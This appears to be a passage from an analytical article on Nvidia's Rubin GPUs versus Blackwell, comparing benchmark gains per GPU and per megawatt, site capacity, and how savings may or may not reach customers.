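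### Why the ratios differ so much

Rubin's gain can be well below tenfold even when it is running a model instead of training one. In a September round of MLPerf's inference tests, 72 Rubin GPUs generated 1,183,327 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, while 288 GB300 GPUs generated 2,705,130, according to Nvidia. That is a gain of 75 percent per GPU. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports 95 percent for the same round, perhaps because it compared Rubin with a smaller GB300 system.

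Response speed explains most of the difference. To write a token, a GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it can use each fetch for many users at once. Serving more users together makes the GPU more productive, but each user waits longer for the next token, so an operator that promises fast answers has to keep the groups small. Rubin's memory is more than twice as fast as the GB300's, so it can serve a larger group at the same response speed. At speeds close to the GB300 rack's limit, that rack can serve very few users, and Rubin's relative advantage becomes very large.

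MLPerf Endpoints, a newer test based on coding and office tasks, shows how this happens. Nvidia required at least 50 tokens per second for each user, counting the wait for the first token, and ran Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The results in Nvidia (2026) work out as follows:

| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Requests served at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
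| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 46 | 1,294 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |

The GB300 system was handling one request per GPU and the Rubin system 32. Rubin's throughput was 28 times the GB300's per GPU and 11 times per kilowatt. The GB300 was running slightly faster than required, at 56 tokens per second, so it could perhaps have served a few more users. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet Rubin's. Across the three models Nvidia tested this way, the gain per kilowatt ranged from 5 to 10 times.

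Nvidia's largest figure, from August, is based on AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded sessions of the programming agent Claude Code. At 160 tokens per second per user, Nvidia measured up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt. SemiAnalysis had not reviewed the result when Nvidia published it. A bigger gain than in CoreWeave's short exchanges is plausible because long agent sessions need a lot of memory for what the model has already read, but the 30-fold figure applies only to one model running near one demanding speed.

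| Test | Work | Blackwell baseline | Measured per | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, July | DeepSeek-R1 at about 150 tokens/s per user | GB200, 2025 software | Megawatt | 10 times |
| Ibarra and colleagues, July | DeepSeek-R1 at up to 100 tokens/s per user | GB300, July 2026 software | Megawatt | About 2 times |
| Nvidia, August | Coding agent at 160 tokens/s per user | GB300 | Megawatt | Up to 30 times |
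| MLPerf Inference, September | DeepSeek-R1, total output | GB300 | GPU | 1.75 times |
| MLPerf Training, November | Seven models | GB300 | GPU | 1.4 to 2 times |
| MLPerf Endpoints, November | Kimi K3 at 50 tokens/s per user or more | GB300 | Kilowatt | 11 times, provisional |

Gains per GPU are larger than gains per megawatt because a Rubin GPU uses more power than a Blackwell GPU. A Rubin rack needs about 200 kilowatts, roughly 1.4 times the 140 or so that a Blackwell rack needs. The twofold training gain per GPU is therefore about 1.4-fold per megawatt, and a 1.4-fold gain per GPU is no gain per megawatt. The rack figures are approximate limits, not power measured during the tests.

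### What a 100-megawatt site gains

Suppose a site has 100 megawatts for its racks and no prospect of more. Its Blackwell racks write 5 million tokens per second, enough for 50,000 simultaneous users at 100 tokens per second each. The owner replaces them all with Rubin:

| Gain | Tokens per second | Users at once | Power needed for the original 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Blackwell) | 5 million | 50,000 | 100 MW |
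| 2 times per GPU | 7 million | 70,000 | 71 MW |
| 2 times per megawatt | 10 million | 100,000 | 50 MW |
| 10 times per megawatt | 50 million | 500,000 | 10 MW |

Doubling the output per megawatt is worth as much to this owner as a second site, without the wait for land, a building and a grid connection. A tenfold gain would be worth nine more sites. Either gain could justify a high price for the new racks, but the owner would need very different plans for customers, network capacity and future buildings depending on which one the racks delivered.

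Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* advertises power-management software that lets an operator install up to 40 percent more GPUs within the same power limit. The software uses power that the operator would otherwise hold in reserve for moments when every GPU runs at full load.

A company with spare power but too few chips would care more about output per GPU. In another July post, about a Blackwell system, CoreWeave called throughput per GPU the metric that "most directly reflects the economics" of an inference service, but for Rubin it led with output per megawatt.

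### Will customers pay less?

A megawatt of Rubin racks costs more to own and run than a megawatt of Blackwell racks, so ten times the output per megawatt would lower the cost per token by less than the factor of ten Nvidia has claimed. Ibarra and colleagues estimate the operator's full cost, including the purchase price, the data center and electricity, at $3.57 an hour for a Rubin GPU, $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200.

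On those estimates, CoreWeave's tenfold gain reduces cost by a factor of nearly 8. Rubin is about 1.5 times cheaper per token than a GB200 with current software at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and 3 times cheaper at 200 to 250. In its August post, Nvidia claims up to 35 times lower cost than the GB300 for coding agents. That would beat its January promise, but only on Nvidia's own measurements of a favourable case.

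The savings on training are small. A Rubin GPU costs 1.5 times as much per hour as a GB300, so it has to train 1.5 times as fast to break even. DeepSeek-V3 would cost about 22 percent less to train on Rubin, but training would cost about 8 percent more in the two tests where Rubin was 1.4 times as fast. A lab might still choose Rubin to finish sooner.

An operator may not pass on even a large saving to the companies that rent from it. If a GB300 rents for $4 an hour and a Rubin GPU generates three times as many tokens, a customer pays less per token at any Rubin rent below $12 an hour. The operator covers its costs at any rent above $3.57. When GPUs are scarce, the rent can rise towards $12 and the operator keeps most of the gain. If operators had idle machines, competition would push the rent down towards their costs.

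In August 2026 the market was much closer to scarcity, as CoreWeave was sold out and its prices were at new highs. Long contracts also delay the effect of any later fall in prices, because a customer that signed at the August price keeps paying it.

AI developers face the same choice when they set prices. They can charge less per token, keep the difference, or use the cheaper tokens to offer a better product. One prospective CoreWeave customer, which makes a coding agent, expected to let its agents work longer on hard problems, so its users might get better code without paying less.
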